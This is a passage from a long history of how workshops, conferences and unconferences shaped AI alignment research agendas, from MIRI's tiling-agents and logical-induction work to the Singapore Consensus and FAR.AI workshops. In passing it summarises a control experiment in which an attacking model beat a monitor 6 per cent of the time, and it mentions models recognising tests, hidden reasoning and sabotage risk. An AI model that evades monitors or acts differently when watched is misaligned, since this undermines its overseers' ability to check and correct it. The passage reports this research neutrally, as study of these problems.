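The related problem from 2009 became known as the tiling agents problem. It concerns an AI that acts only after proving that the action is safe, and that must decide whether to build a successor. The AI could approve the successor if it could show that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness results, a formal system can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" only for sentences that it can already prove. It therefore cannot prove in general that the conclusions of an equally strong system are true. The AI could approve only a weaker successor, which could approve only one weaker still. A tiling agent would be a design that can repeat without this loss, like a pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky brought a draft on the problem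 to the April 2013 workshop, revised it heavily in response to the group's findings, and published it in June. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had met at the Oxford workshop if not before, used proof-checking software to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, as long as none can postpone a task forever.

Fallenstein and Soares organised this work into a technical agenda in 2014. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists its three parts: making an AI's reasoning highly reliable, making it tolerate its designers' errors, and specifying what it should value. The first part included most of the workshop problems, such as decision theory and the trust problem between an AI and its successor. The workshops of summer 2015 in turn took their subjects from the agenda. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference that January,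 gave $250,000 over three years for workshops and research on the agenda's open problems, according to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*. MIRI made more progress than it expected on reasoning under logical uncertainty, but less on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. MIRI had given corrigibility only middling priority, and suspected that the problem might also be harder than expected.

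Work on logical uncertainty led to the agenda's best-known result, logical induction (2016). A reasoner with limited time doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows, such as a digit of π that nobody has computed, so it needs probabilities for mathematical statements. In late 2015 MIRI split the task in two. The probabilities should respect known logical relations, so that those of "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 7" never add up to more than 1. They should also reflect patterns, so that someone who has seen enough digits of π expects as many 3s as 8s before anyone has proved it. The researchers had an algorithm for each half, but the two seemed incompatible. The solution treats a statement's probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. It requires that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on losses can make unlimited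 profits. If prices kept ignoring some pattern, a trader could make unlimited profits from it, so prices that meet the requirement must eventually reflect the pattern. Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* recounts that after the core of the result was in place, the team spent about six months mainly cleaning up the theory.

### Recruits who had already chosen

MIRI set the topics in advance, so by the first of the four tests for these cases, it is hard to credit the meetings with the choice of problems. The tutorials could have been published as papers, and several were. Contact between participants more often changed the approach to a problem or the amount of time spent on it.

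The timing of individual researchers' work also supports this. Soares published his walkthrough of the truth paper on LessWrong before his first workshop, and another on tiling agents the day before it began. The workshop may have helped him get his job, but he was already working on the agenda. Garrabrant's case is even clearer, because he had not yet contacted MIRI when he described his own proposal for logical uncertainty to Demski in December 2013. He knew Demski only as a clever person at a local LessWrong meetup, but Demski had attended a MIRI workshop that July and turned out to have a better version of the same idea. The meetup spared both men a long search for a collaborator, much as moving into the same building did for the Paris labs, but each had chosen the problem before they talked.

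The workshops apparently had a weak effect on people without that prior interest. *2013 in Review* acknowledges that they introduced many new researchers to the agenda but led to less independent work than MIRI had hoped. The 37 promising applicants who did not attend in 2013 would make a useful comparison group, though an imperfect one because some may have attended later. Nobody seems to have traced what they went on to study.

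MIRI's own history also suggests that at least some people could pursue its agenda from outside Berkeley once they knew the problems and each other. A decision theory workshop in March 2010 led to a mailing list, and by MIRI's account much of the later progress on that subject came from people on the list who did not work for MIRI. From 2015 MIRI paid research associates at other institutions. One of them, Vanessa Kosoy, used her own methods to develop a large, separate body of work on logical uncertainty. Salaries probably did more than Berkeley offices to keep such people working on the agenda.

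### The objection from machine learning

Today's AI systems are neural networks that acquire their behaviour through training. Nobody writes down their axioms, and they do not look for a proof before they act, so a theorem about agents that reason this way may not apply to them. To assess the value of MIRI's work, Open Philanthropy collected internal and external reviews of three papers, which it released as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Similar criticism continued a decade later, when Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from empirical work.

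In a reply that Open Philanthropy also published, MIRI agreed that practical advanced AI "will almost certainly not be logic-based". But it argued that any generally intelligent system will have to manage uncertainty about things it lacks the time to deduce, and that a theory of how to do this well should make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people understand. MIRI doubted that anyone could make advanced AI reliable without such an understanding. This is a fair defence of studying the problems, but it supports the solutions less well, because an answer worked out for an idealised reasoner may not carry over to a trained network, and the logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use in practice.

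MIRI also hedged in 2016 by adding a second agenda, on advanced machine learning systems. The agenda was meant for what the *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* describes as a pessimistic scenario, in which powerful AI arrives soon and is not much more principled than current deep learning. That summer MIRI also hosted over 50 people from 25 institutions, including established AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich, for a 22-day series of talks and workshops. The workshop on specifying preferences was the most active, and some participants built test environments for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. With different guests and a different programme, participants in the same office produced work much closer to ordinary machine learning.

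### After MIRI

In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, though it kept supporting some technical research. MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. It also discontinued MIRIx that year.

A new series of conferences on mathematical alignment research, called Iliad, began at Lighthaven that August. *Announcing ILIAD* promised more than 100 researchers and listed agent foundations with three other topics, including singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn, and computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how systems store and process information. Garrabrant and Kosoy were among the speakers. A second meeting followed in 2025, and *Announcing ILIADIII AENEID* invited 150 to 200 people to a third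 in August 2026. Iliad also runs a smaller series devoted to agent foundations. *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* planned for about 35 participants at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in March 2026, as many as MIRI's workshops drew in all of 2013.

These meetings have given researchers a place to discuss the agenda since MIRI changed course, although at the larger ones it shares the programme with theories of trained networks. Its output is small, with ten papers listed under agent foundations and four under tiling agents in Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research. People have evidently kept working on the problems without MIRI, which first posed them, but the presence of Garrabrant and Kosoy suggests that this has depended partly on researchers whom MIRI recruited and paid. Iliad has now started training newcomers itself, beginning with an intensive course in London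 in April 2026. Gietelink Oldenziel has since announced three more fellowship cohorts, all due to start before the end of the year.

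## Conferences that wrote research priorities: Puerto Rico, Asilomar and Singapore

MIRI wrote its list of problems first and then looked for people to work on it. The organisers of some other invited meetings gathered people from many fields to produce a list, and published it as a document on what researchers ought to study. Such a document can reach thousands of people who did not attend. But its writers may have agreed on most of it before the meeting, in which case the meeting deserves credit for the publicity, and perhaps for the funding, but little for the choice of problems.

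### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, helped fund it. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the three founders of DeepMind on the organising committee. The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could pass on what a speaker had said without permission.

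The group photograph names 79 people, and the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) show where most of them worked. Ten came from Google, four of them from DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. About ten were professors of AI or machine learning, including Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Eleven worked in economics, law or ethics. About a dozen belonged to organisations that already studied the risks of advanced AI: MIRI, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The rest included investors, founders such as Elon Musk, and a few doctoral students, including Paul Christiano. Howie Lempel, who was investigating global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy, also attended.

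According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, Nate Soares of MIRI later called the conference a turning point at which academics began to take the risks seriously.

Six days after the guests left, over 70 researchers had signed an open letter calling for work on "robust and beneficial" AI, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), came with a longer document of the same name that gave examples of such research. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. They included three of the best-known neural network researchers, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, none of whom is in the photograph.

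Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the priorities into a short-term and a long-term part. The short-term part begins with economics (which jobs will machines take over, and when?) and with law and ethics, from the liability of self-driving cars to autonomous weapons. It then turns to computer science, under four headings:

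- Verification asks whether engineers built the system right, meaning that it provably meets its formal requirements.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible could empty its container on the floor and collect the same dirt again, which meets the requirement perfectly.
- Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
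- Control concerns whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

The long-term part applies the same four headings to AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Under validity, for instance, it suggests inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what somebody wants by watching what they do. Under control, it discusses corrigibility, one of MIRI's research problems.

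### How much of the list was older than the meeting

Russell and colleagues drafted the document with input from attendees. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who was CSER's director and had been a guest, went further in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the conference "resulted in" the priorities.

But most of the list can be traced further back. Russell and colleagues thank János Kramár and Richard Mallah, who had both helped organise the conference, for major input to the first version. Kramár had also run two of MIRI's MIRIx workshops in Boston the year before. At least eight of the references cite papers by MIRI researchers and their collaborators, and the long-term section on verification describes the obstacle behind the tiling agents problem. An AAAI panel of 2008–09 was another forerunner. Its members doubted that AI would ever improve itself explosively, but they still wanted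 more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

The programme in San Juan also only partly matches the document. Three-hour sessions covered the economy, when human-level AI might arrive, a possible "intelligence explosion", and law and ethics. Verification, validity, security and control take up well over half of the document but had no session of their own, although the session on the intelligence explosion touched on containment and "friendly AI". Guests could have discussed these four topics in the breakout groups on the beach, which met for up to two hours on each of two afternoons and then had fifteen minutes to report back.

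The rival account, that the list recorded agreements already reached, fits the computer science quite well but the combination of subjects less well. MIRI's own agenda contained nothing on labour markets or car insurance, and a list of only MIRI's problems would probably not have attracted LeCun's signature. Placing self-modifying AI next to software bugs that every engineer recognised made the subject respectable to people who had ignored it. That may have been the conference's largest effect on the agenda, even if no problem on the list was new.

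### The grants

Musk announced a gift of $10 million on 15 January, ten days after the conference. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, said the gift was for research grants to implement the open letter's call. The institute invited proposals a week later. In July it announced about $7 million in grants for 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy contributed part of the money.

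The winning projects covered topics from across the whole document. Michael Webb at Stanford studied how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial, and Heather Roff at the University of Denver worked on keeping autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. Three teams, including Russell's at Berkeley, worked on systems that learn people's preferences from their behaviour. MIRI's grant for workshops and research came from the same round. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy, which the document had covered in only a few lines. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on AI systems that explain their decisions to people, a topic with no heading of its own in the document.

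Almost any serious proposal on the effects or reliability of AI would have fitted somewhere in the list, so the grants' apparent close match to it is unsurprising. The document ranges from unemployment to Gödel's theorem, and it states several times that its examples are not exhaustive.

The grantees' earlier work is more informative. The document cites two of Roff's papers on weapons, from 2013 and 2014, and Russell's papers on inverse reinforcement learning from 1998 and 2000. MIRI had published its agenda before the conference. For these three at least, the money paid for more work on problems they had already chosen. The grants may still have mattered a great deal, since a professor with a grant can hire students who would otherwise have written theses on something else. Tracing those students and the roughly 260 rejected applicants from the same call would help show the grants' effect,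 but nobody seems to have followed up either group.

Meeting in person affected the agenda mainly through one guest, Elon Musk. The priorities could have been sent out by email, and most signatories did receive them that way. It is impossible to know whether Musk would have funded research on them without attending the conference, but the short interval between the conference and his funding suggests that it at least influenced the timing.

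### Asilomar in 1975 and 2017

In January 2017 the institute held a sequel at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. All three founders of CSER gave talks or sat on panels, according to CSER (2017). This meeting produced a set of principles. The organisers collected statements from existing reports on AI and society, condensed them, and asked the guests for their views in advance. Small groups then discussed and reworded the drafts at the meeting. The institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of respondents supported in a final survey.

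Five of the principles concern research, 13 ethics and values, and five longer-term issues. The research principles recommend funding, cooperation among developers, and a healthy exchange between scientists and policymakers. They do not pose problems that a researcher could start on immediately. A 90 per cent threshold more or less guarantees this, because a proposal to study one approach at the expense of another would lose the votes of everybody who worked on the other. The procedure also makes the rival account nearly true by design, since the organisers drew the drafts from earlier reports and removed whatever people disagreed about.

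The institute funded more research in 2018, when it gave about $2 million to ten projects on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. These grants are hard to credit to the principles, because the 2015 grants had already supported the same kind of work.

The choice of venue recalled a meeting at Asilomar in February 1975, where about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, discussed recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The previous summer, leading researchers had asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until the risks were clearer. The participants sorted experiments by estimated danger, matched each class to a level of containment, and recommended against doing the most dangerous ones at all. The following year the US National Institutes of Health turned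 this approach into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

The biologists had two advantages over the people who discussed AI at Asilomar in 2017. They were judging experiments that laboratories were ready to carry out, so they could say what precautions each one needed, whereas nobody at the 2017 meeting could name the experiment that would produce a dangerous AI. A single public agency also paid for much of the biologists' work and could withdraw its money, while the companies most likely to build a dangerous AI did not depend on grants.

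The 1975 meeting also created a research problem, because one form of containment required bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and no suitable strain existed. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss, who had been at the meeting, then engineered a disabled form of *Escherichia coli*. None of the 23 principles led as directly to a piece of alignment research.

### The Singapore Consensus

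On 26 April 2025, Singapore's government convened over 100 people from 11 countries, a broader group than had attended the Puerto Rico conference. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and officials from the British, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes. Researchers also came from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and alignment nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and MIRI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result in three parts.

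The first part, risk assessment, covers ways to measure the likelihood and severity of harm, including tests for dangerous abilities and secure arrangements that let outside auditors examine a model while protecting it from theft. The second, development, covers building a trustworthy system by specifying what it should do, designing it to do that, and checking that it meets the specification. The third, control, covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong. The boundary between the second and third parts depends on what one counts as the system. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could be part of the system's design or a control placed around it.

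Some of this vocabulary goes back to San Juan. The 2025 glossary explains verification and validation with the same two questions as the 2015 document, whether one built the system right and whether one built the right system. Both are stock phrases in engineering, but Russell and Max Tegmark, who wrote the 2015 document with a third author, also sat on the eight-person committee that planned the Singapore meeting.

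That committee wrote a draft before the meeting. It based the draft on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments, and on more than a dozen earlier lists of priorities, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute. All participants received the draft and commented in writing and in person. The committee revised it several times and published the 8 May version less than two weeks after the meeting. Song and colleagues describe the document as a synthesis of existing proposals and of points on which diverse researchers broadly agree, which strongly supports the rival account.

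The hosts wanted to show that agreement, and Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says the aim was to "demonstrate substantial consensus" on important areas of research. That February, the United States and Britain had refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit in Paris. Tegmark told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that Paris had left a "misimpression" that people disagreed about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise. A list of surprising priorities would not have suited this aim. The Singapore paper also highlights "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing results, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Topics on which companies or governments had reason to keep secrets were less useful for the list.

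A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, used the same procedure with participants from 13 countries to produce an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). All eight members of the first committee stayed on, and six new members joined. The main structural change was a fourth part on societal resilience, which covers preparing society for failures and misuse that are not prevented. In 2025 this had been a subsection of the part on control. Bengio and colleagues gave it its own part because incidents of misuse and malfunction had multiplied during the year. They also gave more weight to the problem of models recognising when they are being tested, after Apollo Research had concluded that its own tests of one Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Events between the meetings explain these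 changes at least as well as the discussions in Singapore do.

### What funders and governments did with the Consensus

Bengio and colleagues hope that the Consensus will inform research funding. The clearest sign that it has is one sentence in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026). Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for research projects prioritised through the Consensus. She named no funder, sum or project. The funding she mentioned was still only on offer a year after the first Singapore meeting, whereas Musk's money had arrived within two weeks of the Puerto Rico conference.

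Two Singapore government policies may match priorities from the meetings. Teo announced a scheme to accredit independent testers of AI systems, and the 2025 list had asked for research to support independent audits. In October 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting serious AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Shared incident reporting is a recurring priority in the 2026 document. But Singapore had been developing tools for testing AI before either meeting, and incident reporting is an old idea in other industries. Both policies also come from the government that hosted the meetings, so they are weak evidence that the list persuaded anybody else. Officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommend the document to other Southeast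 Asian governments as a research roadmap in *Strengthening global AI Safety*.

Even a clear match elsewhere would be hard to interpret. If the UK's institute or Anthropic now funds a topic on the list, it may be following its own earlier agenda, which the committee copied from. A better test would be a topic that was missing from the committee's sources, was added because participants asked for it, and then attracted researchers. Comparing the draft with the final version would show whether any such topic exists.

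People in the region have at least used the list to start a discussion. In *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub invited people to a workshop on what the 2025 version of the list got right and what it missed, and 38 signed up.

### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, runs the Alignment Workshops, which do not aim to produce a joint document. The workshops began in San Francisco in 2023 and have since been held in New Orleans, Vienna, the Bay Area, Singapore, San Diego and London. They bring machine learning academics together with safety researchers from companies, nonprofits and governments. Several have been held in the same city as a major machine learning conference, so a professor curious about alignment can attend by arriving a day or two early. *San Diego Alignment Workshop (2025)*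 lists a programme committee of five, of whom only Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, had served on the Bay Area committee the year before.

Attendance at these workshops grew from 160 people in October 2024 (Tan, 2024, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*) to over 300 in San Diego in December 2025. Unlike meetings where participants choose the programme, these workshops consist mostly of talks by invited speakers, with time set aside for smaller discussions.

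In 2024 the main sessions covered threat models, monitoring, governance and security, interpretability, robustness and oversight. Most of these headings would also have fit the 2025 San Diego programme, but the talks had become more concrete. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research spoke in 2024 about control, which means arranging safeguards so that even a model with bad intentions could do little harm. A year later Asa Cooper Stickland of the UK's AI Security Institute presented results from attempts to break such safeguards. One team improved the monitoring while another improved the attacks, and after three rounds the attacking model still succeeded 6 per cent of the time when the monitor was allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless actions. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 (2025)* also describes talks on models that notice they are being tested, on reading a model's written reasoning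 for signs of trouble, and on the first report by a leading company on the risk of sabotage by its own model.

Eight people are on the programmes of both meetings, which allows a rough comparison of their topics. Stephen Casper of MIT stayed close to his subject, going from attacks that reveal what openly released models can do to the risks of those models in general. Three others moved towards, or further into, work on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Daniel Kang went from the dual uses of agents to flaws in the tests of them, Atoosa Kasirzadeh from alignment under conflicting values to the pitfalls of AI systems that do science, and Andy Zou from interpretability to the security of agents.

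This is weak evidence of a common direction, and no evidence that the workshops set it. A talk covers only a little of what a researcher works on. In his opening remarks, Gleave pointed out that coding agents had gone from niche to ubiquitous in less than a year, a change researchers could notice without attending a workshop. FAR.AI publishes recordings and summaries, but it does not seem to have compared its guests' work before and after they attended, or to have tracked people who asked for an invitation and did not get one. Academics with no previous interest in alignment would be the most useful group to follow. They resemble the Paris labs that had little in common before sharing a building, whereas the regular speakers already know each other's work.

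At least eight of the San Diego speakers had contributed to the Singapore Consensus that spring, including Bengio, Tegmark, Gleave, Casper and Dawn Song of Berkeley. Song was on both the planning committee in Singapore and FAR.AI's programme committee for 2024. These meetings resemble the travelling circuit that Price described. They give a few dozen people repeated chances to hear what the others think is important, and some of those people then write the lists of research priorities. The San Diego programme also included a panel of leading funders of alignment research, so a newcomer looking for a topic could learn on the same afternoon what the field was discussing and what funders might pay for.

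## Unconferences: agendas set by the participants

FAR.AI chose six themes, including interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, and 11 speakers for its 2024 workshop in Vienna. Nearly 100 people then joined a more informal unconference, according to *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). Participants set the programme at an unconference, so if meetings shape research agendas mainly through whoever sets the programme, unconferences should cover different topics from invited workshops.

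### How participants build a programme

On a Friday in September 2023, 41 people met at the University of Melbourne for five hours. Over lunch they wrote the titles of sessions they wanted to attend on sticky notes and put them on a whiteboard. They grouped similar notes, found volunteers to lead the sessions that had no leader, and cast three votes each. The organisers spread the chosen sessions over four rooms and posted the programme in each. Participants could move between sessions at any time. In their retrospective, *What we learned from running an Australian AI Safety Unconference*, the organisers described the planning stage as "messy / chaotic".

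The details vary between events. At an online unconference in May 2020, participants took turns pitching sessions on a video call, and everyone who was interested waved. The proposer then decided whether to go ahead. According to *Web-TAISU* (2020), the organiser, Linda Linsefors, spent the following morning fitting the sessions to people's preferences and time zones. AISUM25's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a later Melbourne event, calls this step "constrained optimisation". In practice, it means scheduling two sessions at different times if many of the same people want to attend both.

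*What is an unconference?*, by the Swedish consultancy Crisp, describes the format as Open Space under another name. Harrison Owen, an American organisational consultant, devised Open Space Technology in the 1980s after people told him the coffee breaks had been the best part of a conference he had spent a year preparing. Under his "law of two feet", anyone who is neither learning nor contributing should walk to another session.

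Programmers took up the idea in the 2000s. In 2003 the publisher O'Reilly began inviting guests to Foo Camp, where they filled in an empty timetable. Two years later some people who had not been invited helped start BarCamp, which anyone could attend. AI safety unconferences also differ in how open they are, which affects their topics at least as much as the voting rules do.

### From OpenAI's offices to Blackpool

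OpenAI held a machine learning unconference in October 2016, during its first year. OpenAI's *Machine Learning Unconference* (2016) argues that conference talks cover months-old work that much of the audience already knows, so people get more from meals and other unstructured time. The office could hold 150 people, and OpenAI planned to adjust which applicants it accepted to get a good mix.

One block of the schedule was about AI safety. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, moderated it with Nate Soares of MIRI and Jelena Luketina. Krakovna (2016) recalls in *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* that it turned into a broad introductory question-and-answer session. Soares described alternatives to AI systems that pursue a goal as hard as they can. Been Kim brought up a recent European Union regulation on people's right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions.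 Ian Goodfellow, who had organised the conference, brought up adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network misclassify them. All three raised subjects close to their own research. The session may well have introduced machine learning researchers to alignment, but there is little sign that it gave alignment researchers new problems.

OpenAI's *Report from the self-organizing conference* states that many people left with new research ideas, but gives no figures. Goodfellow's conference took place again in 2017 and 2018. In 2017 the participants drew up a new agenda each day, as an attendee describes in *SOCML* (2017).

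A separate series began alongside NeurIPS, the machine learning conference. Manifund's *Horizon Events 2025*, a funding appeal by the organiser Orpheus Lummis, lists AI Safety Unconferences there in 2018, 2019 and 2022. The 2022 event in New Orleans was private and limited to 100 people. Participants could lead a half-hour discussion or give a ten-minute talk. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had confirmed they would attend, so the guest list resembled those of FAR.AI's workshops, which began the following year.

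Linsefors started the Technical AI Safety Unconference (TAISU) in August 2019 at a hotel in Blackpool, England, that houses people working on effective altruist projects. The four-day event had two rounds of scheduling. On the third morning, Linsefors cleared the timetable so that participants could add sessions about ideas that had come up since they arrived.

*TAISU 2019 Field Report* (2019) describes how its author, who had been thinking about AI safety for nearly 20 years, used the event to test three ideas. The first was a variant of the proposal to have AI systems debate each other. After working through the details with other participants, the author concluded that no such variant would fix the weaknesses of debate and expected to drop the idea. The second was "compassionate" AI, which came from two of the least experienced people at a workshop just before TAISU. On reflection it looked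 like a rediscovery of MIRI's early reasoning about friendly AI, and it newly convinced the author that MIRI's decision theory was worth pursuing. The third, a theory of human values, became a blog post within two months. This is unusually specific evidence that an unconference affected someone's research, but it comes from one enthusiastic participant, and the newcomers' idea led an experienced researcher back to an old agenda.

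### Online, mathematical and Australian events

The pandemic moved the 2020 TAISU online. The talks listed in *Discussion Days* include one by Joe Collman on debate, which he was already studying with researchers at OpenAI, and two by Vanessa Kosoy on a theory of reasoning that Kosoy had invented and was still developing. As at OpenAI's event, the speakers presented work in progress.

The Virtual AI Safety Unconference (VAISU) continued the online series. Horizon Omega, Lummis's organisation, ran the May 2024 edition with AI Safety Camp, which organises volunteers into research teams. Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* reports 400 registrations and 40 sessions, but only about 60 to 100 people took part in any of them. An algorithm scheduled the sessions to suit participants' preferences and availability. Participants also voted on a $2,000 prize for the ten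 best sessions.

The organisers of AI Safety Camp run a simpler event, the Minimal AI Safety Unconference (MAISU). They announced an edition for 24–27 April 2026. According to *MAISU 2026*, anyone could add a session on any relevant topic directly to the schedule, without a vote or an algorithm, then choose the time and host the call. Teams from the camp also presented their projects on subjects from advocacy to agent foundations.

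The Iliad conferences on mathematical alignment research are larger and less open-ended. In 2024 the organisers set up five tracks, each with a leader, alongside the sessions that participants proposed. Four were on particular approaches, such as agent foundations and singular learning theory, and the fifth was on how they fit together. For 2025 and 2026 the organisers instead announced a programme led by participants, but they still listed these subjects and added scalable oversight and debate. Applicants therefore knew roughly what people would discuss before anyone proposed a session.

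Another unconference, for about 50 people, took place in Melbourne in November 2025. It was due to open with short talks on recent developments in AI capabilities and governance. Participants would then vote, and organisers would build the timetable on the spot. *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026* lets participants set the agenda for only one afternoon of a two-day programme.

### What participants put on the programme

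The 2023 Melbourne retrospective lists every session with its votes. The 18 sessions divide evenly into three rough groups.

| Group | Sessions (votes) |
|---|---|
| AI systems and alignment | Human-like features of language models (7); types of AI and the societies they might lead to (6); introduction to developmental interpretability (6); what to align AI with (3); examples of tangible progress in AI safety (3); whether to use AI for AI safety work (1) |
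| Policy and communication | Debate on a moratorium (9); talking about risk without sounding crazy (5); coalitions with people worried about current harms (3); getting people to stop thinking of Skynet (2); misinformation (1); an "AI pause" (1) |
| Careers and community | Whether Australia and New Zealand matter for AI safety (6); fundraising (4); building a local scene (4); getting into research (4); moving to San Francisco, Washington or London (2); starting a project (2) |

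That year OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Anthropic published a method for breaking down a small language model's internal activity into features people can interpret, and fellowships such as MATS were training newcomers in mechanistic interpretability. The Melbourne session closest to this work was on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training. Jesse Hoogland led it as an introduction to an existing agenda, and the next year he led Iliad's track on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind that agenda. Careers and community, which a company's research team has little reason to discuss, got 22 of the 69 votes.

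For VAISU, the ten prizewinning sessions give the best picture of what participants valued:

- Steve Omohundro on provably safe AI
- Filip Sondej on preventing language models from reasoning in hidden ways
- Joe Rogero's "We Are Not Prepared"
- Jay Luong and Nicoleta Kyosovska on conscious AI and how the public sees it
- Tianyi (Alex) Qiu on algorithms for moral progress
- Remmelt Ellen on fundamental limits to controlling AI
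- Tse Yip Fai on whether alignment should be only about humans
- Sarah D'Andrea on the practice of AI ethics
- Gergő Gáspár on building local communities
- Madhusudhan Pathak on "artificial wisdom"

The themes of FAR.AI's Vienna workshop that summer were robustness, interpretability, governance, dangerous capabilities, scalable oversight and Guaranteed Safe AI, which is close to Omohundro's subject. Tan gives a similar list for the Bay Area workshop in October. Judging by their titles, none of the VAISU winners was mainly about interpretability, robustness or testing for dangerous capabilities, and roughly half were about ethics or whose interests AI should serve. But the other 30 sessions may have been closer to FAR.AI's themes, and an audience may give prizes to talks that are easy to follow.

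In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) describe safety work at machine learning conferences and inside companies as "heavily slanted toward near-term concerns" and ideas that researchers can test empirically. They run a venue for more theoretical work, so they have some reason to favour this view, but both unconference programmes are consistent with it. Participants seem to choose different topics from company researchers and invited speakers, but they are also different people. Many in Melbourne were new to the field and lived far from the large AI companies, and they would probably have wanted to discuss careers under any format. A fairer test of the format would compare an invited programme with one proposed by the same guests, as FAR.AI could do with its Vienna unconference.

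### How a vote can favour popular topics

An agenda set by participants can still lack variety. Suppose 30 people have three votes each and there is time for three sessions. Twenty work on interpretability, six on testing models and four on agent foundations, and they mostly vote for their own subject. In the table, a reserved slot goes to the most popular session on a subject that would otherwise be missing.

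| Proposed session | Votes | Votes alone | One reserved slot | Two reserved slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: what single neurons do | 26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability: tracing one answer through a network | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpretability: new software | 17 | Yes | No | No |
| Testing: can a model hack? | 13 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing: does a model know it is being tested? | 10 | No | No | No |
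| Agent foundations: what is an ideal agent? | 4 | No | No | Yes |

If votes alone decide the programme, interpretability fills every slot with 70 per cent of the votes. The four agent foundations researchers, who gave their other votes to the two testing sessions, get no session they voted for. With one reserved slot, everyone gets at least one session they voted for. A second reserved slot adds an agent foundations session, which four people wanted, in place of one that 20 wanted. Grouping similar proposals before the vote, as in Melbourne, could have the same effect as two reserved slots because each subject would then have only one session, but somebody still has to decide which proposals count as similar.

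The bias matters only when slots are scarce. The organisers of the *EAGxVirtual Unconference* (2020), an online effective altruism event, built the schedule from vote totals and speakers' availability, so a less popular proposal could miss out on a slot. In Melbourne, three sessions went ahead with one vote each, and the organisers left out only ideas with no votes or no leader. MAISU avoids the problem by letting anyone add a parallel session.

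People can still crowd into the popular sessions at an unconference. *Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning 2018* (Atay, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2019) reports attendance at the third of Goodfellow's conferences. In the first hour, more than 40 people discussed adversarial examples and fraud detection, about 40 discussed forecasting, and five discussed autonomous vehicles. Smaller groups may have better conversations. Krakovna preferred the less crowded sessions in 2016, when the popular ones were hard to manage.

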